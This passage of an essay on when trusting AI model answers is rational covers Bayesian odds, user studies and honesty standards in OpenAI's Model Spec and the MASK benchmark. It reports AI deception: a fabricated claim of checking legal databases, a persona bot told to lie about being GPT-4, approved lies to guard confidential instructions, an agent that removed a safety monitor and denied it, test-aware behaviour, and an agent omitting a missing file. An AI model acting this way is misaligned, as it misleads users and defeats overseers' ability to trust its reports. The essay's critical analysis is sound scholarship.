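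The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten of the pairs that people ask about interact, a "yes" to the neutral question gives odds of 9.5 to 9 that the pair interacts, or a probability of about 51%. Even if a model catches 95% of interactions, its "yes" can therefore be wrong almost half the time, because interactions are rare. If her doctor has already said that one of the medicines causes trouble with many others, she can reasonably start from higher odds.

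### When a second model agrees

Suppose she asks a second, equally accurate model, and it also answers "yes". If the two models' errors were independent, she could multiply their likelihood ratios to get about 90, and she should be about 99% confident. But models trained on the same web pages are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that when the first model wrongly answers "yes", the second does the same 70% of the time, and that when the first rightly answers "yes", the second agrees 97% of the time. The combined ratio is then (0.95 × 0.97)/(0.10 × 0.70), or about 13, so she should be about 93% confident. The second answer raises her confidence by two or three percentage points instead of eight.

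*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger for whole societies. If most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, their ways of framing problems and weighing evidence may converge. AI agents could also fill the web with pages that only appear to be independent sources. A user who then searched for confirmation might find ten pages that agree because they all repeat the same error.

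### How sure is sure enough?

How confident someone needs to be in a model's statement before acting on it depends on what they could gain or lose. If acting on the statement brings a gain G when it is true and a loss L when it is false, they should act only if its probability is above L/(G + L). The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues sets its threshold with the same calculation.

Suppose that taking two interacting medicines would be 100 times as bad as the nuisance of calling a pharmacist, who would know the answer. She should then skip the call only if she is more than 99% confident that the medicines don't interact. A "no" to her neutral question would make her only about 95% confident, so she should call whether the model answers "yes" or "no". The model's answer is good evidence, but at these stakes it doesn't change what she should do. Someone in a pub quiz, who loses nothing by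 being wrong, can give an answer they are only 61% confident in.

### Why familiar ways of checking a source fail

People usually look for signs that a source is good instead of calculating like this. Magnus examines five such signs: the source's authority, its style, the plausibility of what it says, its record on matters the reader already knows about, and its agreement with other sources. With human sources, each sign tends to accompany true statements more than false ones. Magnus argues that with chatbots the signs are less reliable or not reliable at all, since neither an expert's style nor a good record on familiar topics is a safe guide to whether a chatbot's next answer is true.

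In discussing authority, Magnus holds that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world it describes. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Magnus's general claim now looks too strong, since many systems can search and probes have found something close to a representation of truth inside some models. But the lawyers' mistake is still easy to make. A model's statement that it has checked something is weak evidence unless the user can see the check.

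Users can at least reject an answer because it is implausible. ChatGPT once attributed the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a user could tell from the name alone that this is wrong. Magnus denies that plausibility is a reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions, and its expressions of confidence are unrelated to whether its claims are true. But the confidence of some current models is related to their accuracy, as they abstain mostly on questions they would have got wrong.

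Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and asks why anyone willing to consult a traditional source should use a chatbot at all. One good reason is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, if a model suggests a rare diagnosis, a doctor can look it up in a minute.

Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly, and that the familiar methods don't supply one. But a user who has checked many of a model's answers to similar questions has such a reason. The results of those checks are also the evidence she needs to estimate the likelihood ratio.

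Heersmink and colleagues help explain why users may not notice that they lack a reason to believe a model. Models are opaque to most users, who cannot see the training data or how the algorithm works. But they can be transparent in another sense during use, because the conversation flows so easily that people attend to the information and forget about the tool. Models also use the word "I", and ChatGPT's answers appear word by word, as if somebody were typing. Some users come to treat a model as what the philosopher Don Ihde calls a "quasi-other", something less than a person or an animal but more than an object. The more human a model seems to users, the more they tend to trust it. These features make it harder for users to match their trust to a model's accuracy, though they do not make the model less accurate.

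### How people judge answers in experiments

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation, the chance that its answer was right. People generally overestimated this chance on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimate was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of such pairs, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

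People were less confident in a model's answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked accuracy more closely. Their own answers still didn't improve, probably because few knew enough to find a better answer when the model's confidence was low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but didn't make the users more accurate. A hedge helps users choose what to believe only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones, and to get more answers right, they also need another way to find the answer.

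In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with access to a model's answers, links and web search. The model was right on four questions and wrong on four. Participants who saw no display of the model's uncertainty accepted about 82% of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones, so about 62% of the answers they accepted were right. Other groups saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing uncertainty for each step made them check less. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly. The displays may have failed to improve accuracy partly because the model, GPT-4o mini, was often confident when it was wrong.

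People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

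The researchers then showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly affected how people judged the answers, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is reasonable, because an indicator is no longer useful evidence once the truth is known. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. High stakes are a good reason to check an answer, but they don't make it less likely to be true.

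The evidence on length is mixed, so it would be unwise to treat any length of answer as a sign of truth. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which varied how warm and personalised a chatbot's answers were, length did not predict how far the answers changed people's confidence, but personalised answers were also longer, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. They estimate that people recognised a wrong answer 54% of the time if it was of medium length, 25% if short and 31% if long. Only seven of the answers were wrong, so these differences may be due more to a few particular problems than to length.

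Trusting or distrusting a model in general doesn't solve the problem either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of answers, and many preferred the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that designs that force people to think before accepting advice may reduce overreliance, though they require effort.

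### Learning from a model's record

People judge a model better if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 123 students two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student, and the student saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

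In the fifth conversation, students ended up agreeing with the model 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. The researchers expected about 40% agreement by chance, because they had picked a question the student was unsure about. So the students learned from the model's record, but many still gave in to a model that had misled them four times in a row. The model succeeded 76% of the time when its answer was right and 82% when it was wrong, which was not a detectable difference.

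Jones and colleagues report that the model's record had no detectable benefit when participants never saw the right answers. These participants followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Participants who saw the right answers followed the wrong model 21% of the time and the right one 67%. These figures are lower than in the first experiment, and some of the later experiments ended with a question on which the participant was confident. In another experiment, participants followed models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

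Typical assistants aren't instructed to persuade, so these results don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. But they suggest that people can't judge a model's reliability just by talking to it. This is a serious problem because people usually ask a model about things they don't already know, and often aren't told later whether the answer was right.

Even a carefully checked record of accuracy may not extend to unfamiliar topics or to a new version of the model. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" and points out that if one stops giving an answer that people ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer. Some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test, so test results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

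These limits make a record weaker evidence, but still useful. Suppose the woman's evidence for the figures of 95% and 10% comes from an older version of the model. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has made the new version useless on this topic, so that it answers "yes" half the time whatever the truth. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the medicines interact, and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if they don't. If she starts from even odds, she should be about 83% confident after a "yes" that the medicines interact, instead of 90%.

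### What developers could give users to go on

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that an AI system deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it has demonstrable competence, its claims are falsifiable, and it shows epistemic virtues such as truthfulness and humility about its limits. They want tests of competence to cover how well a system keeps up with change. For instance, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update its answers about the Church's position on issues where his views differ from his predecessor's. For uses such as medicine and law, they propose that the public help decide what level of error is unacceptable.

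Falsifiability would help users most directly. Marchal and colleagues want a system to supply an audit trail that gives the evidence for its conclusion, the tools it used, the weight it gave to conflicting sources and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. With such a trail, the woman could look up the study behind a "yes" and see whether it concerned her dose. She would then have a reason to believe the answer apart from the model's general record.

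Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story produced after the fact, and that people sometimes trust a system more merely because it offers an explanation. An audit trail is therefore good evidence only as far as someone can check it against something outside the model, such as the study itself or a log of the software's searches.

### Conditions for rational trust

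It is rational to believe a statement on a model's word if these conditions hold:

- **The user has evidence that the model is accurate on this kind of question.** Accuracy varies too much between topics for a general reputation to be enough, and people judge it badly unless they find out which answers were wrong.
- **The evidence applies to the system in use.** An update or the loss of a search tool can change how accurate the answers are, so older evidence deserves less weight.
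- **The question doesn't suggest its own answer.** If the model would probably have agreed anyway, its agreement is weak evidence.
- **The statement wasn't very improbable to begin with.** Even a fairly accurate model will often be wrong when it reports something rare.
- **The user has no undefeated reason for doubt.** A conflicting answer or a contrary entry in a drug reference can outweigh a good record.
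- **Any confirmation comes from a source that is unlikely to share the model's errors.** Otherwise agreement adds little.

To act on the statement, the user also needs to be confident enough in it, given how harmful a mistake would be. If they aren't, they should check it first, however good the model's record is.

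## What a standard of honesty for models should say

A model is easier to trust rationally if its developer has published rules about what the model may tell people, and follows those rules. Such rules usually call for honesty, but that word covers at least four standards: truthfulness (stating only what is true), sincerity (stating only what one believes), calibration (matching stated confidence to accuracy), and disclosure (revealing what a claim is based on).

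### Four standards that can come apart

A model can meet one of these standards while breaking another. Suppose the woman's two medicines don't interact, but the model believes they do because most web pages are wrong about this. Its "yes" is sincere but untrue. If the medicines do interact, but the model is right about such pairs only 60% of the time, "Yes, definitely" is true but badly calibrated. And if the answer begins "According to the manufacturer's leaflet" when the system never opened the leaflet, it fails the standard of disclosure even if the rest is correct.

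Truthfulness is the standard that process reliabilists need most, because believing a source that states only truths is a perfectly reliable process. It also fits Lackey's view that hearers learn from a speaker's words. Applying it requires no assumptions about the model's mind, but somebody must be able to find out what is true. A strict version is impossible to meet, because even a careful pharmacist who relies on a misprinted reference book would break it.

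Sincerity matters on both the transmission view and the assurance view. On the first, hearers get knowledge from what a speaker knows, so the speaker's words have to match the speaker's beliefs. On the second, an assurance means little from someone who doesn't believe it. Sincerity isn't sufficient on either view, because a sincere speaker may be ignorant or may refuse to take responsibility. A standard of sincerity also assumes that models have beliefs, which is plausible for some facts but not for others. A model that names a different town each time someone asks where the botanist was born has no belief to report, so sincerity would require it to abstain.

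Calibration helps users fit their confidence to the evidence, as evidentialism requires, provided they have some reason to think a figure such as "80% sure" is accurate. To be calibrated, a model needs a signal that varies with its accuracy, and its answers have to reflect that signal. The signal needn't be a belief. Weather forecasters use programs that produce well-calibrated chances of rain, and few people think those programs believe anything.

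Local reductionists and internalists want hearers to have reasons of their own, and disclosing the basis for an answer helps provide them. If the model names the study behind its "yes", the woman can read it. She may also find a defeater, such as the fact that the researchers tested ten times her dose. Disclosure requires the stated basis to be the real one, but models often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. A software log of the pages a system opened is therefore better evidence of that basis than the model's own account.

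### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early proposal that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The proposal aimed for the benefits of truthfulness without demanding perfection.

An evaluator can show that a model's statement was negligent without settling whether models have beliefs, because they only have to show that a competent system would have known better. Showing that a person lied, by contrast, requires showing what the person believed. The pharmacist with the misprinted book isn't negligent, but a model is negligent if it invents a year of birth for Sally Hemings with nothing in its training text to go on.

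The proposal also rules out some falsehoods that a sincerity requirement alone would allow. Suppose a tobacco company trains a model on text that denies any link between smoking and cancer. The model may then sincerely deny the link, but its denial is still a negligent falsehood. The standard can also become stricter as technology improves. A wrong answer about a drug interaction might have been excusable in 2021 from a system that couldn't search, but it is harder to excuse now that software can look up the two drugs in seconds.

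It is hard to decide what counts as "unacceptably likely", and who should decide. A 5% chance of error is tolerable in a pub quiz but perhaps not for the dose of a medicine. Evans and colleagues proposed institutions that would evaluate systems before and after release, but warned that political interests could capture them and use them for censorship or propaganda. That danger is greatest for contested questions about politics and history, and much smaller for drug interactions, where there are accepted ways to settle disagreements. Regulators could therefore start with such subjects.

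### OpenAI's default against lying

OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, rely more on sincerity. The 27 October 2025 version gives every rule and instruction a level of authority (OpenAI 2025). Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Guidelines rank last, and the context of a conversation is enough to override them.

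OpenAI's rule "Do not lie" has user-level authority, which means it applies unless OpenAI, a developer or a user explicitly instructs the model otherwise. By default, the model must not make intentionally untrue statements, including white lies, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. If someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model shouldn't comfort them by saying she will. But it may invent government statistics for a satirical article at the user's request, because the user doesn't expect them to be true.

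The word "intentionally" makes this a standard of sincerity, so a model that sincerely but wrongly tells the woman that her medicines are safe together doesn't break it. OpenAI also asks the model to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential.

In one example of an override, a developer has made a bot called Fred by giving GPT-4 further training on company data, and doesn't want users to know. The developer instructs the model to claim ignorance or deflect if anyone asks whether it is GPT-4. A user asks, and tells the bot to ignore any instructions to hide its identity. OpenAI's approved answer is that the bot isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. The example's heading describes this as a developer instructing the model to lie, and a note warns that using a model's output to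 mislead people may violate OpenAI's usage policies.

This lie deprives users of evidence, though it may look harmless because companies often keep their suppliers secret. Someone who has checked hundreds of GPT-4's answers, or knows which subjects it gets wrong, could otherwise use that knowledge to judge Fred's answers.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that defaults such as truthfulness are anchors for trust, and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from them transparent. This is convincing when the user gives the instruction, as with the satirical article, but a person misled by a developer's instruction usually can't see it.

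### When secrecy comes before truth

OpenAI goes further for information that its higher-level rules protect, such as instructions marked as confidential or details that would help someone make a chemical weapon. If a straightforward answer would reveal such information, the model should answer as if it didn't have it. The outcomes rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. Giving a good answer
2. Refusing to answer
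3. Lying by omission
4. Lying by commission
5. Revealing the confidential information

Suppose a strictly confidential instruction forbids the model to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the model should refuse to say, as it would whatever its instructions contained. If the user asks whether it recognises the text "Never use the word", it should reply that this could be part of a longer phrase, which OpenAI classes as a lie of omission. If the user demands a yes-or-no answer about whether it has seen that text recently, it should answer "NO", which is a lie of commission. If nobody had marked the instruction as confidential, the model should have admitted that it couldn't use the word.

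The argument for these lies is that refusals leak information. If a model refuses only when a user has guessed correctly, the user can reconstruct a secret one guess at a time. A model could avoid both leaking and lying by refusing every question about its instructions. But people can disguise such a question as almost anything, so the model would have to refuse many harmless questions too. OpenAI also expects these situations to be extremely rare unless someone is trying to trick the model.

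The argument is better for some secrets than for others. A secret rule about whether a model may use the word "delve" doesn't affect anyone's beliefs about medicine. But if a pharmacy's chatbot has a confidential instruction to recommend the pharmacy's own brand, a customer who asks about this has good reason to want the truth. The ranking treats both secrets the same. It also makes a model's denial that it has such an instruction nearly worthless as evidence, because a model that followed the ranking could output "no" whether or not it had one.

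### Does a hidden instruction give the user a defeater?

OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what instructions a developer has given the model. The mere existence of hidden instructions doesn't give a defeater to a user who has never considered that there might be any, because a defeater is information and she has none about them. But if a hidden instruction makes the model unreliable on some topic, process reliabilists will deny that the beliefs she forms from its answers on that topic are justified, even though she is blameless.

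A user who has read the Model Spec does have a reason for doubt, because a developer may have given the model hidden instructions, but the doubt is serious only where the developer gains from a false answer. Suppose she asks a shop's chatbot whether any rival sells the same kettle for less. In one shop in five, the developer has instructed the model to answer "no" whatever the facts, and the other chatbots are right 95% of the time. If she starts from even odds, a "no" should make her 80% confident that no rival is cheaper, instead of the 95% it would justify if no shop gave that instruction. If only one medical chatbot in a hundred had an instruction to deny drug interactions, and the rest were right 95% of the time, a "no" about her medicines should still make her about 94% confident.

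The product she is using also matters. OpenAI has promised that customisation of its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, will not override principles above the guideline level, which include "Do not lie". In March 2026 it described this as a commitment never to intentionally use system messages in those products to compromise objectivity or related principles. It encourages other developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. Someone using ChatGPT therefore has less reason for doubt than someone using Fred, as long as OpenAI keeps its promise.

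### When to hedge

OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does. The less sure the model is, and the more harm a mistake could do, the more explicit it should be about its uncertainty. Unlike the rule against lying, this rule is only a guideline, so a hint in the conversation can override it.

For example, a program called MD5 converts any text into a code of fixed length. The model should give the code for "hello", which appears all over the web. For "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend software that can calculate the code. Under a related guideline, if a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it is ibuprofen. OpenAI also treats too much caution as a fault. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right code for "hello" is a minor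 fault, and dismissing a difficult mathematics problem as too hard is a violation.

OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible, but when a model should hedge also depends on the size of the penalties, as with the scoring rule for guesses. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3. To get the highest expected score, a model should abstain if its answer has less than about a 56% chance of being right, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer confidently above that. If a confident wrong answer scores −1.1 instead, the order is the same, but hedging is never the best choice, and the model should answer confidently whenever its chance of being right is above about 52%.

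By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. One reason is that users disagree about what a percentage means. But nobody can tell whether "I think" is calibrated without knowing how often answers with that phrase are right. A developer could measure this and publish the results, for instance that 70% of answers with "I think" were right, compared with 97% of answers without a hedge.

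### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision on 29 October 2026 grouped the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value requires the model to be truthful about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty. This requirement covers sincerity, calibration and disclosure better than it covers truth about the world. A mistaken belief about two medicines seems to belong more under care, another of the five values, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

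Several of the additions concern disclosure. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes new rules for information from memory, files and earlier conversations. The model should distinguish what a user stated from what it inferred. It must not claim to have saved or deleted something unless it knows that it did, and it should answer fully and accurately when asked how it used such information.

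Under the revised rules, the model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks people want to hear. The 2025 version already required that the facts in an answer not depend on how a user phrases the question. A model that obeyed this would give the woman the same answer whether she asked neutrally or wrote "These two interact, don't they?", so her wording would no longer weaken the evidence.

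In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The red-line principles, which include the promises about ChatGPT, are unchanged, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. This rule matters for honesty because people can't supervise an agent that doesn't report its side effects. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The example of Fred is better in this respect because it settles a real conflict between a developer's wishes and a user's interest in the truth.

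OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In March 2026 it explained that training can lag behind the rules, accidentally teach the opposite, miss unusual situations, or produce the right outputs for unintended reasons that don't carry over to new situations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, the week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Users therefore need evidence that a model follows its rules before they can treat the rules as evidence about its answers. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover much of the Model Spec, and reports that its models' compliance has broadly improved over time.

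### Telling lies from errors

An ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a model is sincere, because a wrong answer may be either a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate the two. In each of about 1,500 cases, a model answers a question under pressure to give a false answer, and also answers questions about the same fact in neutral conversations. The benchmark treats a consistent answer in the neutral conversations as the model's belief, and counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. It measures accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

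In one case, the model works for the publicity team of the Fyre Festival, a failed 2017 event whose founder went to prison for fraud, and someone asks whether customers were scammed. The model has lied if it denies this for its client but says it's true in a neutral conversation. The denial would also break OpenAI's rule, because an instruction to promote a client isn't an explicit instruction to lie.

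None of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested was clearly honest in even half the cases. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. The remaining answers weren't all lies, since models also evaded questions or had no consistent belief. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately put them under pressure, so the results don't show how often current models lie in ordinary use. Even if belief takes more than consistent answers, the test still measures whether a model's statements change under pressure, which users also need to know.

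Suppose models A and B each answer 100 yes-or-no questions under pressure. Model A has true beliefs about 90 of them, but 40% of the time it outputs the opposite of what it believes, so about 58 of its answers are true. Model B always states its belief but is right about only 60. They would score almost the same on a test of their answers alone, even though A's developer needs to stop it lying and B's developer needs to improve its knowledge.

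A model can also mislead people without lying, so a test for lies won't catch every misleading answer. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales from twelve monthly files, but the file for June is missing. It adds up the other eleven and reports the total of the files it found, without mentioning that June is missing. Every sentence in the report may be true, and the agent may not have intended to mislead, but the reader gets a false belief about the year's sales. A standard of disclosure forbids this omission without requiring anyone to establish what the agent believed or intended.

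### Why sincerity is not enough

Suppose a model is sincere in 95% of its statements, and 80% of its sincere statements are true. The share of its statements that are both sincere and true is 0.95 × 0.80, so only 76% are guaranteed to be true. The insincere 5% could also happen to be true, which would bring the total to 81%. If s is the share of statements that are sincere and c is the share of sincere statements that are true, then:

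sc ≤ share of all statements that are true ≤ sc + (1 − s)

If c stayed at 80%, making this model perfectly sincere would bring its accuracy to only 80%. Raising c to 99% without making the model any more sincere would guarantee an accuracy of at least 94%. If a process has to be right 90% of the time to justify a belief, no amount of sincerity is enough while c is 80%.

But these averages understate how much sincerity matters, because lies and mistakes tend to occur on different questions. Mistakes are common on topics with little training text, while lies are more likely when a false answer benefits somebody or gets a better score in training. A model that recognises tests may also lie less during them, so a good test record may be a worse guide to how often it lies than to how often it makes mistakes.

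### What to require

A standard should centre on a duty to avoid negligent falsehoods, because outsiders can measure accuracy without settling what models believe. Developers should publish error rates for each subject and each version of a model. The standard should give calibration the same weight as sincerity, since a user who reads "definitely" when the model has a 60% chance of being right may be misled as badly as by a lie. It should also require disclosure of the sources and tools used for an answer and any obstacles encountered, with details from the software's logs where possible.

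The rule against lying needs narrower exceptions than OpenAI gave it in 2025. Users can reasonably ask for fiction, and developers have legitimate secrets, but a developer's wish for secrecy shouldn't be enough to justify a model telling a falsehood to someone who expects the truth. The model could decline to answer instead. Where a refusal would reveal the secret, the product could display a standing notice that the developer has restricted what the model may disclose on that topic. If Fred had such a notice about its origin, its developer could keep the supplier's name private, and users would know not to rely on Fred's answers about which model it was.
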